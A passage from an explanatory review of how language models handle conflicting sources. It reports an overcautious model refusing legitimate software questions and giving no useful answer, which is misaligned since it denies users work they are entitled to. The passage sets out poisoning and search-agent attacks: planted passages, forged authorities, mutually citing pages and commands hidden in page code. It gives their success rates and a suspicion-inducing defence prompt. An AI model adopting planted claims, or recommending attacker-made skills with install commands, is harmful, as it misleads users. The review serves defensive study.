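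The two experiments mostly measure different things. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so a paragraph's publisher was identified only if the text mentioned it. Schuster and colleagues displayed the source prominently and gave both records the same format and nearly the same wording, so neither was more relevant. A model could easily behave both ways, using a source's name when one is given and otherwise favoring the text that best fits the question. Neither experiment shows whether the source or relevance would matter more if a weak source gave the more relevant answer.

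The results on authority still conflict somewhat, since adding scientific references didn't help a paragraph here but appeals to authority made medical claims more persuasive. This is possibly because a reference in a long paragraph is easy to overlook, while a phrase like "according to the hospital" is attached directly to the claim. The models tested here were also much older, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The edits for relevance may have worked partly by making a paragraph easier to interpret, since one of them added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious.

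### Tone and wording

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) compared 19 ways of expressing the same false claim. They took 3,462 facts, substituted a wrong answer in each, and used templates to turn them into nearly 66,000 statements. "The capital of France is London", for example, could become a command to remember it, a report that someone's brother believes it, or a claim credited to the World Factbook.

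After each statement, the researchers asked the model two questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the model as following the context only if it answered yes to the false claim and no to the true one. They analyzed only facts that the model had gotten right without the statement. They tested 18 open models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, and dropped two that got too few of the facts right.

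They then ranked the 19 kinds of statement for each model and looked for kinds that ranked unusually high or low across the remaining 16:

| More persuasive than average | Less persuasive than average |
|---|---|
| Speaking as if to a child | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany..." |
| Commands such as "Remember that..." | Reports of what someone else believes |
| Formal language | Hedges such as "might be" |
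| Appeals to an authority | Questions such as "Isn't London...?" |
| Suppositions such as "Suppose..." | |
| Emotional appeals | |

The right-hand column is mostly reassuring. A hedge, or a report of what a brother believes, gives less reason to accept a claim than a plain assertion does, and models were less likely to accept the claim in those cases. The sentence about Berlin doesn't claim that London is the capital of France.

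Several entries on the left are harder to defend. Talking to a model as if it were a child, or swearing at it, gives no evidence about the capital of France. Suppositions are different, because someone who writes "Suppose London is the capital" may want the model to play along, and answering on that basis isn't gullible. In this experiment, hedging made a claim less persuasive, but expressions of strong certainty, such as "definitely", didn't rank significantly higher than average.

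These are rankings, so they don't show how large the differences were. The claims were also isolated sentences built from templates, so a tone that works in a one-line prompt may not work on a web page, as with the assertive wording Hagström and colleagues studied.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones, while the chat versions of Qwen3 followed them at a high rate at most sizes. Instruction tuning usually made models follow the context less, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed false statements 18.1% more than the untuned version. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning made two older models follow the context more. The newer models' tuning may have included examples that taught them to correct a user's mistakes, but Du and colleagues didn't test this.

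### Repetition and majorities

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repeating a claim could overcome a preference for better sources. They set one record from a government office against a conflicting record from social media, the highest and lowest types in their ranking, and presented the social media record in three ways. In the first, two users each had their own copy of the table. In the second, both users' names appeared above a single table. In the third, one user's table appeared twice.

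| Social media record | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, two tables | 33.90 |
| Two users, one table | 6.17 |
| One user, same table twice | 30.04 |

Every model switched to favoring social media over the government office when a table appeared twice, but the models still favored the government when two users shared one table.

The models responded strongly to extra text and only weakly to an extra source, which is close to the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies. If two users found the date independently, they provide the same evidence whether or not their names are in the same table, so the layout shouldn't matter. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so by the earlier calculation its factor is 1.

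Repeating a record marked "No source available" also reversed the models' original preference, so that they mostly chose it over a record from a named source that appeared once. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither record had a source, so named sources still had some influence, but usually less than a second copy did.

Part of the explanation may be that repeated text gives attention heads more places to copy from, or adds more tokens associated with one answer. This is only a guess, because Schuster and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals. The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could remove before they reach the model. Reworded copies on the web are harder to detect.

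Majorities can also move a model away from something it knows. In another test, Xu and colleagues showed models a conversation in which other AI agents gave a wrong answer. As the number of opposing agents grew, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on its worst-supported facts and from 90% to 80% on its best-supported ones. When just one agent gave the right answer, the model did much better than when all of them were wrong. Solomon Asch found something similar in his conformity experiments, where a single dissenter made people much less likely to go along with a group.

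People often rely on majorities as well. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for factual questions with one definite answer each, and paid workers to compare the results. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported different answers. The workers' most common stated reason for choosing an answer was that most of the results agreed on it, though they also considered whether a source was trustworthy and whether the answer fitted what they already knew.

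Following a majority is a reasonable strategy when the sources are independent. But it often isn't possible, because at least half the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. The workers could also see which website each result came from, so they could notice when several came from the same one. Models could likewise notice the repetition in the repeated tables, which showed one username twice, but they still favored the repeated claim.

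### Training a model to discount copies

To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect in all four model families, but of the 13 models, only the largest Llama consistently returned to its original ranking of sources.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. The training compared two versions of the model: the original, which stayed fixed, and a copy whose behaviour they adjusted. The copy learned to minimise

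loss = 0.2 × D(original, no repeat; copy, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original, no repeat; copy, with repeat)

where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first part keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second part penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. After this, a short extra round of training used only the first part, to help restore the original preferences.

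The training data contained 1,500 examples with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the trained model with government offices and social media users as sources, which weren't in the training data. They also told the trained model to assess credibility, so the improvement isn't due to training alone.

| Comparison | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after |
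|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Against a record with no source, repetition had an effect of 45.9 percentage points before training, enough to reverse the 29.6-point preference for the government office. Training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% but kept 72.5% of the preference, so repetition was no longer strong enough to reverse it. The same was true against social media, where the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

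The improvement on new kinds of source suggests that the model learned something about repetition in general and not just a list of names. But the new tests used the same table format and type of question, and they covered only a single small model. The researchers don't know whether the method would work on ordinary web pages, where a repeated claim might be a copy or an independent confirmation. A model trained to ignore every repetition could miss the confirmation.

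This training also does not help a model recognise a false label. With training and prompting, the model's preference for government offices over social media rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so a forged government name would have more influence on it than on the original model.

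## Experiments on order, position and formatting

Moving a passage within the context window can change a model's answer, even though the passage's content and source stay the same. People often confuse two ways this can happen. When only one passage answers the question, its position may affect whether the model finds it. The order of two passages that give different answers may affect which answer the model adopts. For example, a model could find a museum's page anywhere in the window and still favor whichever of two conflicting museum pages came first.

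### Finding a fact in a long context

The best-known experiment on position concerns a single relevant passage. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each one. Only one passage contained the answer. The others came from a search system that looked for related text without it. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer and measured how often each model got the question right. With 20 passages, the results were:

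| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. Its scores formed a U shape, high when the answer was near the start or end and low when it was in the middle. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on a sample of 500 questions. But the U shape was much weaker in some models. Claude-1.3's scores varied by only about 4 percentage points, and LongChat-13B's rose only slightly when the answer was in the last passage.

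In a simpler test, models had to look up one random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, while the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6% right when the matching pair was at the worst position in the list. When the researchers put the identifier before the list as well as after it, that model got every lookup right. Apparently, it had done worse partly because the identifier came only after the list. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

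These results don't fit the strong claim that models trust everything in their context equally, since a model that did would use the tenth passage as readily as the first. But ignoring the tenth passage doesn't show good judgment either, because that passage was correct.

Later tests with longer contexts gave conflicting results about which positions were best. *HELMET* (2024) used up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often used facts in the middle better than facts at the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) suggests why the results differed. The drop in performance on text in the middle was clearest when the input filled no more than half the context window. In fuller windows, the advantage of the beginning faded and models favored text near the end.

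On simple lookups, several newer models are no less accurate when the fact is in the middle of the context. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a fact at 11 positions and found no notable variation in accuracy. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 planted facts wherever they were, even with its window almost full. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no loss of accuracy in a Claude model with up to 97.5% of its window filled. Each question in that test named a drug, a target and an assay, which together identified a single answer. The paper suggests that such facts may be easier to find than passages about a topic.

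In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models couldn't answer from training. They varied the length of the text and the position of the facts, and asked 30 questions each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found explicitly stated facts almost perfectly at every position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy had the clearest U shape across positions, and on questions that required inference it fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

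The wording of the prompt also mattered. When GPT-5 mini's context window was full, instructing it to admit when the text didn't contain the answer reduced its accuracy on facts the text did state from 89% to 72%, because it refused to give answers that were there.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through a full context window. GPT-5 mini got all ten right when most of the facts were near the two ends, and none right when they were clustered in the middle. The researchers treat this as proof of a structural weakness, citing a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that it arose by chance. That calculation assumes the ten answers were independent, but they all came from one quiz on one text, so the result needs repeating.

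Length is now a more consistent problem than position. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower across the whole range than across texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The loss was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, although the model remained very good at learning from examples in the prompt. A simpler explanation for some of these losses is that the test cut out the middle of any text that exceeded a model's context window.

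*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) likewise concludes that newer models have largely overcome the "lost in the middle" problem but still lose accuracy on long inputs. On a depression-detection dataset, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53% once the input exceeded about 70,000 tokens.

If a model answers 6 pm when a page in a long context gives 8 pm, it may therefore simply have missed the page. A researcher can check by also asking the model what time the page gives.

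### Why position matters

Part of the explanation is causal attention, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why this favors the beginning of the context. Suppose each token in a three-token context divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each token. The second token is by then an equal mix of itself and the first, so after two layers the third token gets 61% of its information from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

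Wu and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, even when attention is unequal, provided the weights stay within certain bounds. Their proof covers networks that consist only of attention layers.

Position encodings, which tell a model where tokens are in relation to one another, can have the opposite effect. Common versions weaken attention to distant tokens. For one of them, Wu and colleagues calculated how far back the most influential token is:

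distance = t ÷ (eᵐ − 1)

Here m is how strongly the encoding weakens attention with distance, and t is the number of layers after the first. If m is 0.1, the most influential token is about 95 tokens back when t is 10, and about 190 back when t is 20. Extra layers therefore shift influence towards the beginning, and a stronger encoding shifts it towards the end.

Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks favored early positions more strongly, but there was no U-shaped preference for both ends of the list. The U shape appeared when the match was always first or last during training and the network had position encodings.

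Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues instead that the U shape exists before any training. Because each layer adds to a token's hidden state, the last token keeps much of its own information. Wu and colleagues' equations leave this out. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes it. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of each token's influence were about 85% closer to the measurements than those of simpler versions.

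But at the end of the context, the advantage Chowdhury derives applies only to the final token. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the question came after the passages, so this advantage doesn't directly explain why models did well when the answer was in the last passage.

Training can offset much of the position bias that comes from a model's architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the answers in short segments of those texts, to teach the model that any position could matter. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the drop in performance on information in the middle of the context. Similar training could explain why some newer models do equally well at every position.

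### Choosing between two conflicting passages

When two passages disagree, a swap test can separate a model's preference for one answer from its preference for a position. The researcher shows the same two passages in both orders. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.70 when its passage comes first and 0.40 when it comes second:

content preference = (0.70 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.55

position effect = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.15

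Coming first adds 0.15 to A's 0.55, giving 0.70, and coming second subtracts 0.15, giving 0.40. If the model always gives one of the two answers, B has a probability of 0.60 when first and 0.30 when second, so its position effect is also 0.15. A researcher who tried only one order would conclude that the model clearly prefers whichever answer came first, when it only slightly prefers A.

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the same two factors gives the same result in either order, so the order should make no difference unless it is itself evidence. Search engines, for example, usually put the most relevant results first, so a model could reasonably give the first one slightly more weight. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation for their results by telling models that the passages were in random order. The advantage of the first position shrank slightly, but the U shape remained.

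A model that has to choose between options labeled A and B may also favor one of the labels. For this reason, *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), which pairs images and speech recordings with conflicting text, swaps the labels as well as the order.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran a swap test with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had two real web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. On average, the six open models they tested answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with no page, 91.6% with only the correct page and 42.5% with only the incorrect one. With both pages, the order mattered:

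| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Position effect (percentage points) | Answers that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 9.7 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 7.6 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 6.9 | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 4.5 | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 3.6 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 1.1 | 11.4% |
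| Average | 82.5% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 18.6% |

All six models did better with the correct page first, though the difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance. The position effect understates how many answers depended on the order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On average, the models answered about 15% of the questions correctly only when the correct page came first, and about 4% only when it came second. Even Qwen3.5-9B, with almost no overall position effect, changed its answer on about one question in nine.

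Changing the order could reverse even an answer that one of these models had given a high probability. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of nearly 100% with the supporting page first, but gave "no" nearly 100% when the same two pages were reversed. However, Han and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so no model could reply that the pages disagreed. They also turned off the reasoning mode in the two Qwen models that use it by default.

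Models differ in whether they favor the first or second passage. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models chose between a claim from a reliable source, such as Wikipedia, and a conflicting one from Reddit. When Wikipedia came first, Llama 3.3 70B was about 19 percentage points more accurate, while GPT-4o was about 22 points less accurate. The order had no clear effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. An attacker who put a false page first would therefore be more likely to mislead Llama but less likely to mislead GPT-4o.

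*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the effect of order varied widely by model and by type of conflict. It was generally smaller in reasoning models, and o3-mini was the most stable. Reasoning before answering may reduce the effect, but reasoning models also differ from others in other ways. Running the same model with its reasoning turned on and off would be a better test.

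Order can influence models even when they notice a conflict. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models detected a conflict between documents more than 89.8% of the time. Once the context held a document on each side, adding more had less and less effect, and the paper suggests that the early text acts as an anchor. But paraphrases lost their effect faster than distinct documents did, which would also happen if the models were discounting repeated evidence. A swap test would help show which explanation is right.

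### Passages from a real search system

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the passages and their positions. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of test with tests on passages that search software had retrieved.

In the controlled test, the prompt contained one relevant passage and four that were unlikely to mislead the model. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy followed the usual U shape, but a shallow one. It was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Across the models and datasets, position changed accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points.

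The researchers also measured each irrelevant passage's distracting effect. They gave a model the passage alone, told it not to answer unless the passage contained the answer, and measured the probability that it answered anyway. Highly distracting passages did more harm at the beginning or end of the context than in the middle. Relevant passages also helped more in those positions.

They then took the top five passages from a search and tried several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the model's favored positions. With the best search software, the results were:

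| Model | Original search order | Random order | Best-ranked passages in favored positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

None of the orders was significantly better than a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the search software, which tends to rank both relevant and highly distracting passages near the top. Moving the top results into favored positions therefore moves both kinds of passage there. With the better search methods, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten.

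This is good evidence that reordering a handful of search results won't do much for overall accuracy. Order could still affect individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out, as they did in the health questions. The distracting passages only lacked the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a page that states a false answer as fact.

### Formatting

A prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy even when the wording and order stay the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave open models a few worked examples of a task and varied the formatting without changing the meaning. An example of such a change would be replacing the colon after "Answer" with a dash. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models,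 more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity.

The 76-point gap is the largest in the study, so it is weak evidence of how much a layout change usually matters. It is also a gap in task accuracy, and a model can fail a task without believing anything false.

Some of the variation may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises the question of whether sensitivity to prompts is a fault in the models or a result of how researchers evaluate them. Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80 of 100 questions under each of two layouts. With the first layout, it always replies with just the letter. With the second, it writes a full sentence for 50 of its right answers, and the scoring software accepts only a letter. Its measured accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, although its choices haven't changed. Researchers can measure this effect by rescoring the same answers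 by their meaning.

The studies here provide little evidence on whether headings, tables or lists make a model more likely to repeat a claim. *Facts as First Class Objects* suggests that structured facts are easier to find, but each of its questions had one correct answer and no competing false one. Schuster and colleagues used tables for both conflicting records, so their results can't show whether a model favors a table over a paragraph.

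A direct test would give the false closing time in a sentence, a bulleted list and a table, and pair each version with the same correct page, in both orders. It would need many models, because Sclar and colleagues found that a format that works well for one model often doesn't for another.

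## Simulated attacks on search and research agents

Most of the experiments so far put the false claim straight into the context window. An outsider who wants someone else's assistant to give the wrong museum hours has more to do. A search has to return the outsider's page, the software has to pass the relevant text to the model, and the model has to adopt the claim in its answer. The overall chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

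Pr[adopted] = Pr[page returned] × Pr[text reaches the model | page returned] × Pr[adopted | text reaches the model]

Suppose a search returns the page half the time, the sentence about closing hours reaches the model in 80% of those cases, and the model then adopts it half the time. The attack succeeds 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5), but an experiment on deference would find a rate of 50% because it measures only the last step. Simulated attacks can measure the earlier steps too, but some assume that those steps succeed.

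### Planted passages in a fixed collection

In *PoisonedRAG*, an early test of both retrieval and answering, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from each of three datasets and chose a wrong answer to each. They then added five short false passages per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine ones. The retrieval software picked the five passages most similar to each question. With the smallest collection, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

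Comparison attacks showed that planted text had to be both retrieved and persuasive to work. Text that only repeated the question was always retrieved, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer just 3% of the time. Strings optimised to steer the model succeeded 2% of the time because the software never retrieved them.

The 97% success rate is weak evidence of how a model chooses between true and false passages, because about 96% of the passages it received were planted. When the software retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones filled the extra places and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. The attack also succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering. Removing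 exact duplicates made no difference, because the five planted passages were worded differently.

### Planted results in a simulated web search

Search agents read results from the open web, where an attacker's page competes with many others. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, simulated this with a system called SearchGEO. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, which means writing web pages so that AI-generated answers include them.

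The researchers wrote 44 questions, split equally between health, finance, law and consumer technology, and saved real Google results for each. They then replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages promoting a false claim, usually about an invented product. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the planted pages promoted "GlucoBalance Pro". The agent's first search always returned the planted pages. If it then searched for something different enough, it got genuine results from the live web.

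An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the product, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". The researchers tested 13 models on each question with six kinds of planted content, making 264 attacks per model. Without planted content, no model recommended any of the attackers' products.

| Planted content | Average of 13 models | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
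| A command to the agent, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| False evidence, hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page from a forged authority | 14.2% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 29.5% | 65.9% |

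Across all six kinds of attack, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, the highest rate. These figures depend heavily on the mix of attacks, half of which were of kinds that rarely worked on any model. On the other half alone, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would be about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's would still be zero.

Smaller models were generally easier to mislead than larger ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 was misled at a rate of 12.5%, DeepSeek V4 Flash at 20.1%, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 9.1%. The company also mattered, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 21.2%, was misled more often than several smaller models from other companies.

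The models with low rates also behaved differently from one another. Claude Sonnet's answers often noted that some results looked coordinated and relied on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied more on learned knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times and so retrieved many more genuine pages.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models accept whatever is in their context. Claude Sonnet rejected the planted product in all 264 attacks, and even Gemini 3 Flash rejected it more than half the time. Claude Sonnet may still be vulnerable, since a true success rate of about 1% could have produced the same result even if the attacks had been independent. The attacks reused the same 44 questions, so they provide less evidence than 264 independent attacks would.

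A failed attack can still change an answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer toward the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the same model's answer when nothing was planted. When a forged authority and two pages citing it failed to produce a recommendation, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15.0% of cases. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, because shifts this large also occurred in 2.5% of the failed attacks that used hidden commands, a method that almost never worked.

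### What the simulation assumes

In SearchGEO, the agent's first search always returns a planted page near the top, so the success rates measure only what happens after that. If an attacker could get such a page into half of the relevant searches, Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4% attack success rate would fall to about 16%. The experiment doesn't estimate how often attackers manage this on a real search engine. The saved results also didn't reflect changes in ranking over time, and about 30% of the genuine ones contained only a short summary because the page was behind a paywall or blocked automated copying. A model comparing pages may therefore have had less genuine text to read than on the live web.

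GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first drafts of the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested. To check whether its drafts had favored it, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, which changed GPT-5.4-mini's result in at most one case. Opus also agreed with all of GPT-5.4-mini's judgments on a sample of answers. But those answers were GPT-5.4-mini's own, and it had recommended a planted product only twice in the main test, so the agreement is weak evidence that it correctly recognized such recommendations by Gemini or DeepSeek.

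Other simulations have produced higher rates. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Dong and colleagues put one unreliable website into real search results in 300 test cases, and that the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time against the most vulnerable system. Misinformation that was hard to verify was the most dangerous. The survey also describes work by Li and colleagues, where agents often diluted the influence of a single planted page by checking others. The attack succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add a coordinated entry to the results of every search, including those the agent ran to check earlier results.

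### False evidence and hidden commands

Two of the attacks in SearchGEO hid text in the code of a page that looked harmless to a human visitor. They differed only in the hidden text. In one, it was a command to recommend the product, and in the other, it described a made-up study that had found the product effective. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 1 of 44 cases with the command and 8 of 44 with the false study.

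This is direct evidence that a model can resist commands planted in a page but still accept planted evidence. On the other 12 models, though, hidden commands worked in only about 0.2% of cases and hidden evidence in about 1.1%. Visible false evidence worked much more often, but it often involved more pages, and the researchers didn't test a visible command. So the difference between commands and evidence doesn't by itself explain the gap between 0.3% for hidden commands and 37.2% for mutually citing pages.

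Older models followed planted instructions much more often. As a comparison in their study, Zou and colleagues planted passages that told the model what to answer to a particular question, and these succeeded in 62% to 93% of cases. Training against prompt injection since then probably explains part of the drop. But the older test also placed the commands in plain text, asked for a short factual answer instead of a product recommendation, and often filled most of the context with planted passages.

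Chen and colleagues argue that existing safety training mainly addresses instructions, whereas false evidence may contain no instruction for the model to disobey. An agent that ignores every command it finds on web pages must still use some of the evidence it finds, because its task is to search for evidence and use it.

### Copies and apparently separate sources

The researchers also varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. With pages that seemed to agree independently, such as a forum thread, a news article and an institutional brief, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Adding copies of a single page from a forged authority made almost no difference.

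The position of the pages in the search results also had no clear effect. Attacks using three apparently independent pages succeeded 77.3% of the time with the pages at the top of the results, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. With only about 44 questions per position, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but the test can't rule out a moderate effect. In the main experiment, the same three pages at the top had a success rate of 72.7%, which gives some idea of how much the rate varies between runs.

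The result for copies seems to contradict the earlier experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which showing one user's table twice was enough to make models favor social media over a government office. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- The models in the earlier experiment had only the conflicting tables to go on. Gemini 3 Flash could recommend any product or none, and it had learned about many of the established alternatives.
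- The repeated table was two of the three tables in the context. Three copies of a web page were at most three of ten search results.
- The earlier experiment measured changes in probability, while SearchGEO recorded only whether the answer recommended the product.
- The earlier experiment used older models, which answered immediately. Gemini 3 Flash could search again before answering.

SearchGEO also used different text for the copies and the separate sources. The copied page came from a forged authority, while the apparently independent pages included other kinds of source and made different arguments. Adding one of those pages therefore added new reasons to choose the product as well as another source. A cleaner test would show the same three pages twice, once under three publishers' names and once under a single publisher's name.

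By Bayes' rule, Gemini 3 Flash responded fairly reasonably to the number of pages, given how they looked. It went wrong because one attacker had written all of them.

The attack using pages that cited each other is more worrying. A review repeated the forged authority's finding and a forum post cited both, so any reader could see that they shared a source, yet this attack had the highest average success rate of the six. Part of its advantage may come from the forged authority, which the apparently independent pages didn't always include.

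### The cost of distrust

A model that never recommended anything would avoid every planted product, but it would be useless as a search assistant. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. These add-ons, called skills, give the agent abilities such as booking travel or running a payroll. Installing a malicious skill could do immediate damage, so a wrong recommendation matters more here than in an ordinary product search.

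The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini ten such questions, first with real search results and then with three planted pages promoting an invented skill.

| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
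| Planted | Recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In all ten of its failures, GPT-5.4-mini also gave the exact command for installing the invented skill. It had recommended a planted product in only 2 of 264 cases in the main test. The researchers suspect that the model relies mostly on learned knowledge, which may explain the difference. During training, it would have learned about established supplements and password managers, but probably very little about skills for a new agent. The question would then be close to a data void for the model, leaving it with little knowledge to weigh against the planted pages.

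The failure extended beyond OpenClaw. On 18 matched questions about OpenClaw and two similar products, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet accepted none. A model's low attack success rate on one kind of product therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another.

Claude Sonnet's distrust was more specific. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the skill only had to read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four cases. When given genuine results, it did not wrongly reject a competing agent in any of three tests, or other developer tools in any of eight. Both the product and the stakes seem to matter, but these samples are too small to show how often Claude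 rejects legitimate software in general.

The main test would have missed this problem, because it counted only recommendations of planted products. A model that refuses to answer scores the same 0% on that measure as one that correctly tells good pages apart from bad ones. Any comparison of models by attack success rate should also report how often the models reject something genuine.

### A prompt that tells the model to be suspicious

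Chen and colleagues also tested a defence prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked kinds of evidence by reliability and told the model to check whether a site was authentic, to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and to treat all web content as potentially hostile.

| Planted content | Gemini 3 Flash, without and with the prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
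|---|---|---|---|
| One page from a forged authority | 27.3% → 25.0% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 25.0% → 4.5% |
| Three pages that seem to agree | 72.7% → 54.5% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
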